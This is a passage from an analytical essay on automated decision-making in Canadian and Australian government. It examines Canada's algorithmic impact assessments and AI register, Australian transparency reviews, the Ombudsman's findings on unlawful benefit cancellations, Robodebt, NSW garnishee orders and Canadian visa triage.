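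For small decisions, though, a quick review afterwards can be enough. When the parks agency's program refuses a $60 refund to the woman whose sister has died, the message could include a phone number and a note that staff can consider special circumstances. If 2 per cent of 100,000 applicants call and each call takes ten minutes, the calls would take officials about 333 hours, a fiftieth of the time they would need to read every request. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepts that decisions with short-term, easily reversed effects need less scrutiny than harmful ones. A court might still object that the program refused the other applicants without anyone considering their cases, but most people would probably prefer this arrangement to waiting weeks for an official to read a routine request.

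It only works if the official who answers has the power to pay and is willing to use it, and if the caller gets an answer within days. The 2024 draft's standard of timely, effective and easily accessible recourse describes the same conditions. Benefits are different because the recipient may need the money for this week's rent, and restoring the payment next month would not undo the harm. In those cases, the agency should call the recipient before it stops the payment.

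## What published assessments and agency websites show about compliance

Canadian departments must publish an AIA for every system the Directive covers, and Australian agencies must publish information about how they make decisions. Anyone can check online whether they have done so. This is a reasonable test of openness but a poor test of discretion, because a department can publish a complete AIA for the benefit program and still have officers who never question a cancellation.

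### Counting the Canadian assessments

Early on, departments had submitted only one AIA, which came from the Treasury Board itself, according to a Globe and Mail report cited in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an article in the Canadian innovation publication Research Money. The Treasury Board replied that institutions were responsible for posting their own results and that more would follow. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a paper by Secretariat staff members Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, reports that there were five by the time of that review in 2022. The World Privacy Forum counted 22 in August 2024.

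At least three more assessments have appeared since. The border agency's Open Government Portal record for Remote Reporting, a smartphone app that uses facial recognition, dates from November 2024. The federal police, the RCMP, added one for a transcription and translation tool that December. The immigration department added one for facial recognition in the passport program in August 2025. That makes at least 25, if no department has withdrawn an earlier one.

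Nearly half of the published AIAs are for systems at the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. These examples from the portal show the range:

| Publisher | Subject of the AIA and year of release |
|---|---|
| Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada | Triage of overseas temporary resident visa applications (2022), privately sponsored refugees (2022), post-graduate work permits (2023), passport facial recognition (2025) |
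| Veterans Affairs Canada | Mental health benefit (2022), disability benefit (2024) |
| Royal Canadian Mounted Police | Sorting images of child sexual exploitation (2024), transcription and translation (2024) |
| Public Health Agency of Canada | Recognising proof of vaccination in ArriveCAN (2021) |
| Public Services and Procurement Canada | AI assistant for a backlog of pay cases (2024) |
| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Knockri, a staffing pilot (2024) |

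Two of these are about the government's own employees. Until April 2023 the Directive covered only services to people outside government, so a department could automate hiring without an AIA. The Open Government Portal records for the staffing pilot and the pay assistant both appeared within about a year of the change, so at least two departments seem to have noticed it.

The portal's search listings give the publisher, the dates and a short description, but not the impact level. The Directive requires a human to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level I, so the total of 25 can mislead on its own. To count how many of these systems must leave the final decision to a human, a reader has to open each result.

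The dates on the records are not much help either, because a recent change isn't necessarily one of the scheduled updates that departments have to make. The records for ArriveCAN, the staffing pilot, the RCMP's image tool, both Veterans Affairs benefits and three immigration programs all changed between 20 and 22 November 2024. Five departments are unlikely to have reassessed eight systems in the same three days, so someone probably made a routine change to the listings.

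The quality of AIAs also varies. Secretariat officials told the World Privacy Forum that AIAs are better when lawyers and program specialists work on them with technical staff. IT departments often ran the earlier ones, and Benoit Deshaies of the Secretariat suggested that technical experts with no background in law or social impacts may be ill-equipped to complete them. For example, a programmer filling in the form for the benefit program could describe the data and the algorithm accurately but miss that the word "may" in the statute gives the decision-maker discretion.

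### Why there were so few at first

Bitar and colleagues, writing for a consultation and not officially for the government, offered three explanations for why there were only five AIAs in 2022. Systems from before April 2020 were exempt. Many departments had moved staff and money to the pandemic response. Many institutions may also not have known about the Directive or which systems it covered.

The wording made that last problem worse. At the time, the Directive applied to systems used to "recommend or make" a decision, and some readers concluded that a system with a smaller part in the process was exempt. The drafters had meant to include any system that could influence the decision, even one that only recognises text in a client's documents. A department that read the wording narrowly would have seen no reason to complete an AIA, and the omission would not show on the portal because it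 lists only completed assessments.

Departments also published some early AIAs only after the systems were in use. This was poor practice but not clearly a breach, since the Directive did not yet specify when departments had to publish them. Peer reviews were even less visible because departments did not have to publish them.

Nobody had faced discipline under the Directive by 2022. The possible consequences range from training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. Bitar and colleagues thought their existence could still help keep officials accountable. The team in charge of the Directive had to review it every six months, so it was likely to be working on one or even two reviews at any point in the year, which left less time for telling departments what the Directive required.

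In the fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat aimed to "increase and verify" compliance. The word "verify" suggests that in 2024 it had no routine way to confirm that departments complied. Besides asking for signed compliance reports, it proposed to publish a yearly summary of them on the portal. The summary would show how many systems departments considered covered, which is the number outsiders most need. It would still leave out any department that wrongly concluded that the Directive did not apply.

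### Why 25 out of 409 is not a compliance rate

Calculating a compliance rate from the count of AIAs requires the number of systems that should have had one. Several larger numbers are available, but dividing by them would be misleading.

The oldest figures come from Shared Services Canada, which provides IT services to other departments. According to Bitar and colleagues, it documented more than 300 AI projects across the government in the fiscal year 2019–20 and found about 80 per cent of federal institutions exploring AI. Comparing those 300 projects with the five AIAs may overstate non-compliance. The fiscal year ended on 31 March 2020, the day before new systems had to comply, so any project already finished by then was exempt. Others were at an early stage and may never have gone into use.

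The newest source is the federal AI register, which the Government of Canada announced in November 2025 in *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*. It covers more than 400 systems at 42 institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found 44 per cent of the systems in development and 39 per cent in production. The 25 AIAs amount to about 6 per cent of the register's entries, or 16 per cent of the roughly 160 systems in production.

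Neither figure measures compliance, because the register covers AI in general and the Directive covers only systems that help to make administrative decisions. Many entries could lack an AIA for a good reason:

| Systems on the register | Example or share | Does the Directive require a published AIA? |
|---|---|---|
| Still in development | 44 per cent of entries | Not until just before launch |
| At an excluded agency | The Canada Revenue Agency's detector of fraudulent transactions | No |
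| General office tools | CANChat, a chatbot that several departments use | Not unless it contributes to decisions about clients |
| Developed or bought before April 2020 | Systems from earlier decades | Not until the department significantly modifies them |
| Supporting officers' decisions | A tool that highlights "essential details" in applications to hire foreign workers | Very probably, once in use |

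The column for a system's main users may be the most confusing, because an internal tool can still have a large effect on people outside the institution. Das and colleagues report that institutions deploy 86 per cent of the systems internally. Officers use the tool in the table's last row, but an employer may be affected if its application lacks the details the tool checks for. The border agency's Security Screening Automation, which identifies "pre-determined areas of concern", also seems to need an AIA, unless the national security exclusion applies.

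Suppose a researcher reviewed the 160 systems in production and decided that 30 were within the Directive. If 24 of those had a published AIA, the compliance rate would be 80 per cent. If the researcher took a broader view of what helps to make a decision and counted 60 systems, the same 24 AIAs would give a rate of 40 per cent. Two honest researchers could get very different rates because the count depends largely on how each department uses its tool.

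Compliance is hard to check from the register. The fields that Das and colleagues list include the users, status, developer and data sources, but not the impact level or whether the Directive applies. Nearly a quarter of entries do not specify the data the system uses. Teresa Scassa, a Canadian law professor, asked for links to the AIAs while the register was still a proposal. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, she writes that they are meant to be on the portal "(and some are)". A link from each entry to its AIA, or a sentence explaining why there is none, would fill most of these gaps.

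The register is also incomplete, but it is hard to know by how much. According to the OECD, the government assembled it from material it already had, including AIAs, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A system that never came up in those sources could easily be missing. Of the federal government's more than 200 departments and agencies, 42 appear in it. The Secretariat calls the register an early version, and between January and March 2026 it asked the public how to improve it. The Government of Canada promises in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* to report on the answers in autumn 2026.

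Researchers outside government have tried to map these systems. Das and colleagues describe work by Joanna Redden, who requested government documents and mapped how Canadian public bodies use large data sets. She and others found the systems hard to trace because documentation was scattered and agencies disclosed little unless asked. Independent lists can therefore reveal systems that a department has not disclosed, but they are even less likely than the official register to be complete.

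### What the register leaves out about officials

*Bureaucratic Silences* examines how departments' entries described the software, the administrative process around it and the judgement of the people who use it. Das coded each description with a framework for studying algorithms in public agencies, and the four researchers settled disagreements by discussion.

Departments wrote a good deal about the software but very little about the staff who use it. They often said the purpose was to reduce workload or clear a backlog. They rarely explained how they train staff to interpret the output, recognise failures or combine it with their own judgement, even for systems used in medical assessments and security screening. Some were open about uncertainty, usually by calling a system a pilot. Others did not mention errors when describing classification or summarising, which any system will sometimes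 get wrong.

One entry is for a system that checks identity documents when people apply for a Social Insurance Number, which Canadians need in order to work. The department says automation applies "when certain criteria are met". This could mean the system handles clear cases and sends blurred or unusual documents to an officer, which would be a sensible way to handle exceptions. But it is unclear from the phrase who wrote the criteria, whether an officer can disagree with them, and how many applicants fall outside them. Das and colleagues think the phrase plays down the uncertainty and leaves officers to deal with the difficult cases.

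The researchers conclude that departments present AI as "reliable tooling" rather than as decisions people can contest. This describes the entries fairly but may be too harsh on the departments. A short entry that omits training does not prove that staff had none, and the researchers acknowledge that they studied how departments describe their systems, not how officers work. They also did not calculate how often independent coders would have agreed, which matters because the finding depends on interpreting what the entries leave out. Still, a claimant usually could not find out from the register whether an officer could override the computer.

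### What Australian agencies put on their websites

Australia has no equivalent collection of AIAs, so the best evidence comes from agency websites. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) examined the websites of 23 federal agencies. To choose them, it found 64 statutes that allow a computer program to make decisions, then identified the agencies that could use those powers. One of the oldest provisions, from 2001, lets the responsible Secretary arrange for a program to make any decision that an officer may make under social security law. On its face, this includes decisions that call for judgement.

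The legal basis for the review was the Freedom of Information Act 1982, which requires agencies to publish "operational information", meaning the information they use to make decisions or recommendations that affect the public. The OAIC considers that this includes the use of automated systems. The Act also protects people from unpublished rules. Suppose the welfare agency never cancels a benefit if someone telephones before the deadline, but has not published this rule. A recipient who would have called had she known could argue that the agency must not hold the missed deadline against her.

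The reviewers checked whether an ordinary person could find out, through fairly simple searches, that an agency automates decisions. They read each agency's publication plan and its AI transparency statement, an official account of how it uses AI, and searched its site for phrases such as "automated decision". They then looked elsewhere for evidence, such as media articles or independent reviews, but did not ask the agencies anything.

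| What the agency published | Agencies | Of these, agencies with outside evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| It uses automated decision-making | 4 (17%) | 3 |
| A mention, without confirming use | 9 (39%) | 2 |
| No mention | 10 (43%) | 1 |

The OAIC's headline figure of 74 per cent refers to 17 agencies for which the reviewers found neither an admission nor outside evidence that they automate decisions. This does not show that the agencies were hiding something. The OAIC notes that an agency can have a power to automate and never use it, and it did not treat these agencies as lacking transparency.

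The figure is also slightly uncertain because the OAIC's text and table of results differ. The text counts two agencies, or 9 per cent, as likely users that had not disclosed their use. The table shows outside evidence of use for three such agencies, which would leave 16 agencies, or 70 per cent, in the unknown group. With 23 agencies in total, a difference of one changes the figure by more than four percentage points.

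The outside search found evidence of automated decisions at only three of the four agencies that openly use them. Since it missed an agency that was willing to talk about its system, it could well have missed some that were unwilling. The unknown group probably includes some users, though four cases are too few to estimate how many.

### An accurate statement that leaves out the calculator

One regulator in the review, which the OAIC does not name, has a clear and easy-to-find AI transparency statement. In it, the agency says that it does not use AI in compliance or decisions without human oversight. But the reviewers found in an explanatory document for the agency's legislation that its online portal automatically calculates fees. The agency's claim may be true, since a fee calculator is not AI, but someone who relied on the statement would still think that a person was involved in every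 decision.

Australia's AI policy has the same gap. The gap matters because relatively simple rules-based systems account for most automated decision-making in the federal government, according to an Attorney-General's Department statement quoted by the OAIC. The OAIC therefore recommends that agencies disclose every type of system they use for decisions, from calculators to machine learning.

The four agencies that did disclose their use of automation each provided something useful. The Department of Veterans' Affairs listed the services that may involve automation and the statutes that allow it. Services Australia had a page on the subject and described three broad types of automation. The Australian Taxation Office gave a readable example about refunds of franking credits, which are tax credits on dividends. The health department identified who authorises automation.

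None of the four explained clearly how it used automation in practice. The reviewers found no published policy on automated decisions at any of the 23 agencies. One agency said in its AI statement that it had such a policy, but the reviewers could not find it on the website. Without a published policy or business rules, an outsider cannot tell whether a program only checks dates and payments or also decides a question that the statute leaves to an official.

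The OAIC did not collect explanations from the agencies, but a fairly obvious one is that its own publication guidelines did not yet state that agencies had to disclose automated decision-making. An agency could have followed those guidelines in good faith and left the subject out. The OAIC acknowledged the omission and committed to adding automated decisions to the guidelines as an example of operational information.

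Besides covering every type of system, it recommends that agencies publish:

- the statute that authorises automated decisions, and whether the agency uses that power
- a list of the decisions involved, with examples that are easy to understand
- any policy on when and how the agency automates decisions or recommendations.

The list of decisions would help most in protecting discretion. If the parks agency published "camping refunds" on such a list, a lawyer could look up the statute, see the word "may", and ask who considers the bereaved visitor's request. The Robodebt royal commission wanted agencies to go further and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, who could check whether the program lets an official exercise discretion. The Attorney-General's Department was working on a wider legal framework in response.

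### The new privacy duty

From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will separately require the government agencies and businesses it covers to state in their privacy policies whether they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. This duty also applies where a program does only part of the work, if that part is substantially and directly related to the decision.

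The OAIC stresses that agencies will have to meet both this privacy duty and the existing duty under freedom of information law, because the two differ in what they cover. For example, the regulator's fee calculator charges organisations, so it may involve no personal information and no decision about an individual. The regulator could then leave it out of its privacy policy, but would still have to publish the information under freedom of information law. The program that refuses a $60 camping refund might also fall outside the privacy duty if the loss is not significant.

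The benefit program would almost certainly be covered, since it uses a recipient's records to stop her income. A woman who read the agency's privacy policy from her hospital bed could learn that a computer is involved in cancelling payments. She would need the statute or a published policy to learn that an official may let her payment continue, and the reviewers could not find such a policy at any of the 23 agencies.

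## What Australian investigations found when agencies automated discretion

In April 2022 the Australian Parliament changed "must" to "may" in a provision on cancelling unemployment benefits, which made cancellation under it discretionary. The agencies that ran the scheme did not update their computer system. For almost 27 months it kept cancelling payments as if cancellation were still mandatory, and 964 people lost their income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, published in August 2025, is the fullest official account of how automation removed an Australian agency's discretion.

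### What the official had to decide

People on unemployment benefits must meet requirements such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, sets the penalties for those who don't. People enter a "penalty zone" if they collect enough demerit points and officials assess them as capable of meeting the requirements. The first failure in that zone costs a week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the person loses the payment for at least four weeks and has to apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, while Services Australia, which pays the benefits, decides on the penalties.

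Before the change, an official applying section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act had to decide whether the person had persistently failed to meet the requirements and whether there was a reasonable excuse for the latest failure. If the failures were persistent and there was no reasonable excuse for the latest one, the official had to reduce or cancel the payment.

Since April 2022 the same two findings have allowed but not required the official to impose the penalty. The official must also consider whether a penalty is appropriate in the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum for the bill mentioned penalties that would have no practical effect or would be otherwise inappropriate. Its example was a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. Even if that person has no excuse beyond forgetting, an official could reasonably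 think that four weeks without income is too much.

The software left no room for this, because it cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials did not consider the new question on their own initiative either. A person took part in every cancellation, so a rule requiring only "human involvement" would have been met each time, even though no one involved knew there was still something to decide.

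DEWR had legal authority to automate under section 6A of the Act, which treats a computer program's decisions as the Secretary's own. The Ombudsman still concluded that the agencies acted "contrary to law" in the cancellations, which supports the view that a deeming clause like section 6A does not make a decision lawful when discretion has been fettered. The Ombudsman's opinion is not a court ruling, but DEWR does not dispute it and now also calls the cancellations unlawful.

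The volume of work can't explain what happened either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report published in December, counts 985 unlawful decisions about the 964 people, or about 37 a month nationwide. Spending half an hour on the extra question for each decision would have taken officials less than 19 hours a month in total.

First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those who lost payments, compared with about 16 per cent of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. Many of the files therefore contained circumstances for an official to consider. Officials may already have weighed some of these when they looked for a reasonable excuse, so the figures do not show how many people would have kept their payments if officials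 had used their discretion.

### How the agencies missed the change

DEWR's staff drafted the amendment believing it would change nothing in practice. They told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that its purpose was "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". The explanatory memorandum also said that no changes to processes were expected. This is probably the best point in the agencies' favour, since Parliament had that assurance when it passed the bill. But the memorandum described the new flexibility in broad terms, and the words Parliament enacted put no express limit on it.

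DEWR's policy staff knew that the system cancelled payments automatically, and thought its lawyers knew too. The lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. DEWR later explained that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions", but the system had been automating those decisions since 2018.

Services Australia nearly caught the problem. When its staff saw the draft bill in April 2021, they asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After a meeting on 27 April, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its work. The bill went to Parliament a month later. Services Australia could not give the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached its conclusion about the bill's effects.

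After that, the ordinary quality checks were unlikely to find the fault. DEWR tested whether the system followed its business rules, but such a test will pass if the rules are as out of date as the code. Services Australia had a tool for finding decisions that the legislation didn't support, but its users believed the legislation supported these decisions.

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on a different matter noticed the problem. The law had changed 17 months earlier.

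### The Ombudsman's guide and the failures

The Commonwealth Ombudsman compared the agencies' conduct with several passages of the 2025 guide. The last row of this table adds the guide's advice on planning for errors:

| Advice in the guide | What happened with section 42AF(2) |
|---|---|
| A system should not constrain officials' discretion or lead them to overlook relevant matters | Recording "no reasonable excuse" cancelled the payment at once |
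| Get independent external legal advice before automating a discretion | DEWR gave no legal consideration to the amendment's effect on automated cancellations |
| Test from the legislation upwards, after each modification and throughout the system's life | DEWR could not show that its tests compared the system with the law |
| Have a remediation plan before the system goes into use | DEWR first wrote to the people affected 11 months after stopping the cancellations |

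By 2019 the guide already included the warning against constraining officials, so both agencies could have read it while they were discussing the bill. The firm instruction to get outside legal advice is new in the 2025 edition, so it is a little unfair to judge decisions made in 2021 by that edition.

The testing advice also has a weakness. It applies each time agencies modify the system, but the problem in this case was that nobody had modified it. Only the more general advice about continuous monitoring would have applied. Citing the section of the Act in every business rule was probably the simplest precaution, since a search for "42AF" would then have found this rule.

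### Ten months from warning to pause

DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for legal advice on the problem its outside lawyers had noticed. It received a draft in March 2024, stopped the cancellations on 4 July, and received the final version in September. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as it learned of the risk, but thought the draft advice gave DEWR enough reason to act well before July. If the cancellations were spread evenly over time, between 110 and 150 came after that draft.

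By continuing to cancel payments while it waited for a final legal opinion, DEWR passed the risk of being wrong to people living below the poverty line. If it had paused, some people would have kept payments that an official could lawfully have cancelled. But DEWR could have cancelled those payments later, while people who had already spent their rent money on food could not wait for the legal opinion.

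DEWR told the Ombudsman's office in late November 2024, nearly five months after the pause. In the meantime, the system cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different provision, section 42AM, which applies to people who fail to reconnect with their employment service. DEWR paused those cancellations in September.

The Ombudsman made seven recommendations. DEWR should not resume the cancellations until it had fixed the errors and could ensure that decisions would comply with the law, and it should issue a set of digital protections that Parliament had required in 2022. The other five were addressed to both agencies:

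- set out who checks automated systems when legislation changes
- train decision-makers and policy staff every year in administrative law, including discretion
- check continuously that the scheme complies with the law
- plan how to find and correct errors that affect many people at once
- fix problems quickly and tell the Ombudsman about them promptly.

DEWR accepted all seven recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it. Most of the seven are about how the agencies work together, which fits the evidence, since a programmer could have added another question to the screen fairly easily but nobody had asked for one.

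### Putting the cancellations right

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that by 1 December 2025 DEWR had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80. The average was about $1,445, or roughly four weeks of the basic payment.

DEWR paid only people who, in its view, would have kept their income if an official had used the discretion properly. It argued that the government's compensation scheme covers actual loss, so someone had to review each case. This has some logic, because a person whose payment an official would have cancelled anyway lost no money through the error. But reviewers in 2025 had to guess how an official would have used the discretion in, for example, 2022, often from files compiled for other purposes.

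The Ombudsman found the approach neither fair nor reasonable. A cancellation was still unlawful and had immediate consequences, even if a lawful one might have followed. People DEWR turned down had to supply information about events from up to three years earlier, and anyone with further losses, such as late fees on a loan, had to make another claim. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation. In February 2025 Services Australia was still warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation, although DEWR had paused those cancellations seven months earlier.

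DEWR has since changed its method. According to its status page, it began inviting likely claimants to apply in October 2026, and people can also claim for non-financial losses. On 26 October, it resumed cancellations under section 42AM and suspensions for refusing work. In his August 2026 statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's Secretary, Simon Duggan, kept section 42AF(2) on hold until safeguards are ready, which he expected in early 2027. He repeated a government commitment to involve humans in key parts of the process and to use discretion properly where the law requires it.

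The Point (2026) reports that the government has budgeted $44 million for this work, much of it for human decision-makers. The new staff will still need good information, because an official who receives only "missed appointment, no excuse" has little basis for exercising discretion. In the December report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the private employment providers who record people's failures did not tell Services Australia enough about those people's circumstances.

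### Robodebt and the guidance of 2004 and 2007

Robodebt, the best-known Australian failure of automated government, has less to do with discretion than people often assume. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, the forerunner of Services Australia, compared people's reported income with their tax records. If someone did not supply better evidence, the department spread the annual figure from their tax records evenly over the year. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so a student who worked only in the summer could appear to owe money for the winter.

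Officials have no discretion over the size of a debt, so under Principle 1 of the Administrative Review Council's 2004 report, a computer could have calculated it, provided the computer used the right income for each fortnight. A system can therefore comply with the principles on discretion and still be unlawful.

In 2015 agencies also had the Council's other principles and the 2007 guide, but this advice did not prevent Robodebt. The royal commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt an example of what can go wrong when frameworks for design are "missing or not followed", in a passage the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes. The commissioner also thought that removing human involvement was a key factor in the harm. Officers had previously looked into mismatches and could ask employers for records, but under the automated version recipients had to find their own old payslips.

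The Commonwealth Ombudsman had already investigated the scheme in April 2017 and criticised its design and launch, saying the department should have tested it more thoroughly with users, introduced it more gradually and consulted more outside groups. But the Ombudsman accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department held, and did not settle whether averaging was lawful. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that it did not fit the legislation. The royal commission found that officials had withheld this advice from the Ombudsman.

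Consulting a lawyer before automating does little good if the people running the system can set the advice aside. The 2014 lawyers were right, but the scheme went ahead. The outside lawyers in the cancellations case were also right, but DEWR took almost ten months to act on their warning. The guide doesn't make anyone responsible for ensuring that legal advice is acted on.

Two of the commission's recommendations concern automated decisions in general. In recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider legislating for a consistent framework under which people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain their automation on their websites in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. In recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider creating or expanding a body with power to monitor and audit automated systems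 for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

### Bank accounts in New South Wales

Revenue NSW, which collects unpaid fines for New South Wales, is a useful comparison because the discretion was clear in the legislation. Under the state's Fines Act, the Commissioner of Fines Administration "may" issue a garnishee order, which requires a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account. Because Revenue NSW is a state agency, the Commonwealth guidance was not written for it and did not bind it.

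From 2016 a program selected the debtors and issued the orders without an official looking at them. According to the NSW Ombudsman's 2021 report *The new machinery of government*, the number of orders grew from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. Some people who lived on welfare payments found their accounts empty.

After the state's Ombudsman raised complaints about this, Revenue NSW set a minimum balance that an order had to leave in the account and screened out people whom the system identified as vulnerable. In 2019 it also had an official authorise the orders before the system sent them. The minimum balance must have spared many people hardship, but it is a fixed rule, so it would not help someone who had just received a payment meant for a funeral.

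In a legal opinion the NSW Ombudsman published with the report, two barristers concluded that the original, fully automated process was not lawful, because the Act gave the decision to a person and no authorised person had made it. Having someone authorise the orders is an improvement only if that person considers whether to make each one. The agency was issuing 1.6 million orders a year, or about 6,400 every working day. Even if many of these went to several banks about the same debtor, an official approving a list that long could hardly consider each person on it.

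The Fines Act, which Revenue NSW applied, did not then have a clause allowing a computer to make decisions, unlike the federal social security law that DEWR applied. Lawyers and investigators still found the same fault in both agencies' systems.

### What investigations cannot count

Investigators can explain a failure in detail. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had the emails from April 2021, the departments' conflicting explanations and the dates of the legal advice. The Ombudsman could therefore see that two teams were each relying on the other, which no published assessment or agency website would have shown.

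But three cases cannot show how often agencies automate a discretion unlawfully. Other systems under the 64 federal statutes that the OAIC identified may work properly, or they may have faults that nobody has looked closely enough to find.

The compliance scheme gives good reason to suspect the second, at least for older systems. By September 2024 DEWR had identified five separate programming errors in it. The first two wrongly kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone, and the repairs caused a third. DEWR paused one power after another as its reviews went on, and by March 2025 it had stopped four kinds of penalty decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also cites a Guardian report of an analysis that put illegal cancellations at more than 300,000. Although that was not the Ombudsman's own finding, it suggests that the full total may be far higher than the 964 people.

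Consultants from Deloitte reviewed the computer system for DEWR and found that the system's logic did not match the policy or the intent of the legislation. DEWR later had to replace the published report with corrected versions, most recently in February 2026, according to the web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The Ombudsman based its finding about section 42AF(2) on the wording of the Act and the agencies' own account of what the system did, so that finding does not depend on Deloitte's.

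To estimate how common the problem is, someone would have to pick a sample of powers agencies have automated, including ones nobody has complained about, and compare the statute with the code for each one. The body proposed in recommendation 17.2 could do that.

### The proposed framework

The government took up recommendation 17.1 through a public consultation, which the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* describes as a step towards a consistent framework for government services. The department's consultation paper, released in late 2024, explains that consistency is lacking because some statutes only authorise an agency to use a computer, while others add safeguards. Its example of a statute with fuller safeguards is a 2024 Act that created a register of the sender names businesses use in text messages, so a company registering its name may have better statutory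 protection than a person losing a benefit.

The first five consultation questions were about what the rules should contain. The department asked about safeguards before a system starts, for the system as a whole, and for each person affected by a decision. It asked how to balance openness with protecting sensitive information about agencies' processes, which is a fair concern where publishing a rule would help people commit fraud. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney answered these questions in its submission (HTI, 2025) and also called for investment in public service staff and support for independent oversight bodies.

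The case for binding rules looks strong after Robodebt, because the department could ignore the existing guidance. The cancellations case complicates that argument, because the agencies missed the word "may" in section 42AF(2), which was binding law.

They also failed to meet a second binding duty in the same Act. The 2022 amendments required DEWR's Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR drafted one but delayed issuing it so that it would be consistent with the Attorney-General's Department's work on a promised general law. This left people without the specific protection Parliament had already required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have issued the framework and amended it later. DEWR consulted on a new draft in September 2026 and aims to have it in force in 2027,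 five years after the duty began, according to DEWR's consultation page.

A general statute would also require agencies to check old systems that work well, and a small agency might delay a useful program because it could not afford the assessment. These drawbacks are reasons to set priorities and deadlines, and perhaps to exempt trivial calculations. They are weaker reasons to rely on guidance alone, because DEWR's reviews and compensation payments have also been expensive.

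In July 2026 the Australian government moved to regulate automated decisions, with the Attorney-General in charge, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reported that month that the government's AI safety considerations also include the framework.

The most concrete proposal is a bill that Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced on 7 September 2026. At that date, it was before the House of Representatives with no recorded vote. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Parliament, has a machine-written summary of the bill, which the site warns may contain errors. According to the summary, the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions.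 Agencies would have to assess risks beforehand and explain decisions to the people affected, and high-risk systems would need a way for a human to override them. The bill would also create a public register and allow the Commonwealth Ombudsman to review and audit systems.

This would combine the Australian test of discretion with something like the Canadian test of impact. But DEWR could not have obeyed a ban on automating discretion without recognising that section 42AF(2) gave officials one, and it did not recognise this for 17 months. An Ombudsman with the power to audit could have compared the Act with the system without waiting for the department to notice.

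## What Canadian immigration files and court cases show

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, published nearly half of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessments (AIAs), and applicants it refuses can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. Outsiders can therefore compare the system design described in an AIA with what an officer wrote about a particular person.

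For a visitor, student or temporary worker, the officer often has to decide whether the person will leave Canada when the authorised stay ends. Under the work permit regulation, an officer "shall" issue the permit once this and the other conditions are established, so the word "may", which signals discretion, is missing. The officer still has to use judgement, because predicting whether someone will leave means weighing family, work, savings and past travel. A computer could displace that judgement.

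### How the department sorts visa applications

The department first tried data analytics in a 2018 pilot on online visitor visa applications from China (IRCC, *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*). *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) counted three such systems by 2020, one of them for India. In January 2022, the department extended the method to every visitor visa application from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

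Applications pass through two sets of rules, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a lawyer's account that draws on files released under access to information law. For China, officers in Beijing wrote the first set using statistics and past cases. Software produced the second by testing millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and keeping those that had consistently occurred with the same outcome in earlier files. These rules form a decision tree, a series of either-or questions that leads each application to a single end point. One question might be whether Canada has approved the applicant for a visit in the past ten years, since IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives some applicants with such an approval as an example of simple cases.

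Suppose one applicant visited her daughter in Toronto a few years ago and went home on time, while another has never travelled abroad. The tool may class the first application as routine and approve its eligibility, meaning she meets the requirements of the visa itself. An officer then checks for security and criminal concerns and makes the final decision. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the officer can overturn the tool's approval at this stage. The second application goes to an officer for a full review. The tool never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

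IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists a few programs in which a system can make the final decision to approve an application, including electronic travel authorisations and an emergency scheme for Ukrainians. IRCC says an officer may still approve a Ukrainian's application if a rule removes it from the automatic process.

This is close to the approve-only design that the Australian Ombudsman did not rule out in 2019. Applicants who are approved quickly have little to complain about, but the others may be at a disadvantage because the software learned from past decisions. If officers used to refuse a certain group too readily, the software would have few approvals from that group to learn from, and people in it would keep missing the quick route. An officer would still consider their applications, but they would wait longer.

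### Impact levels and peer review

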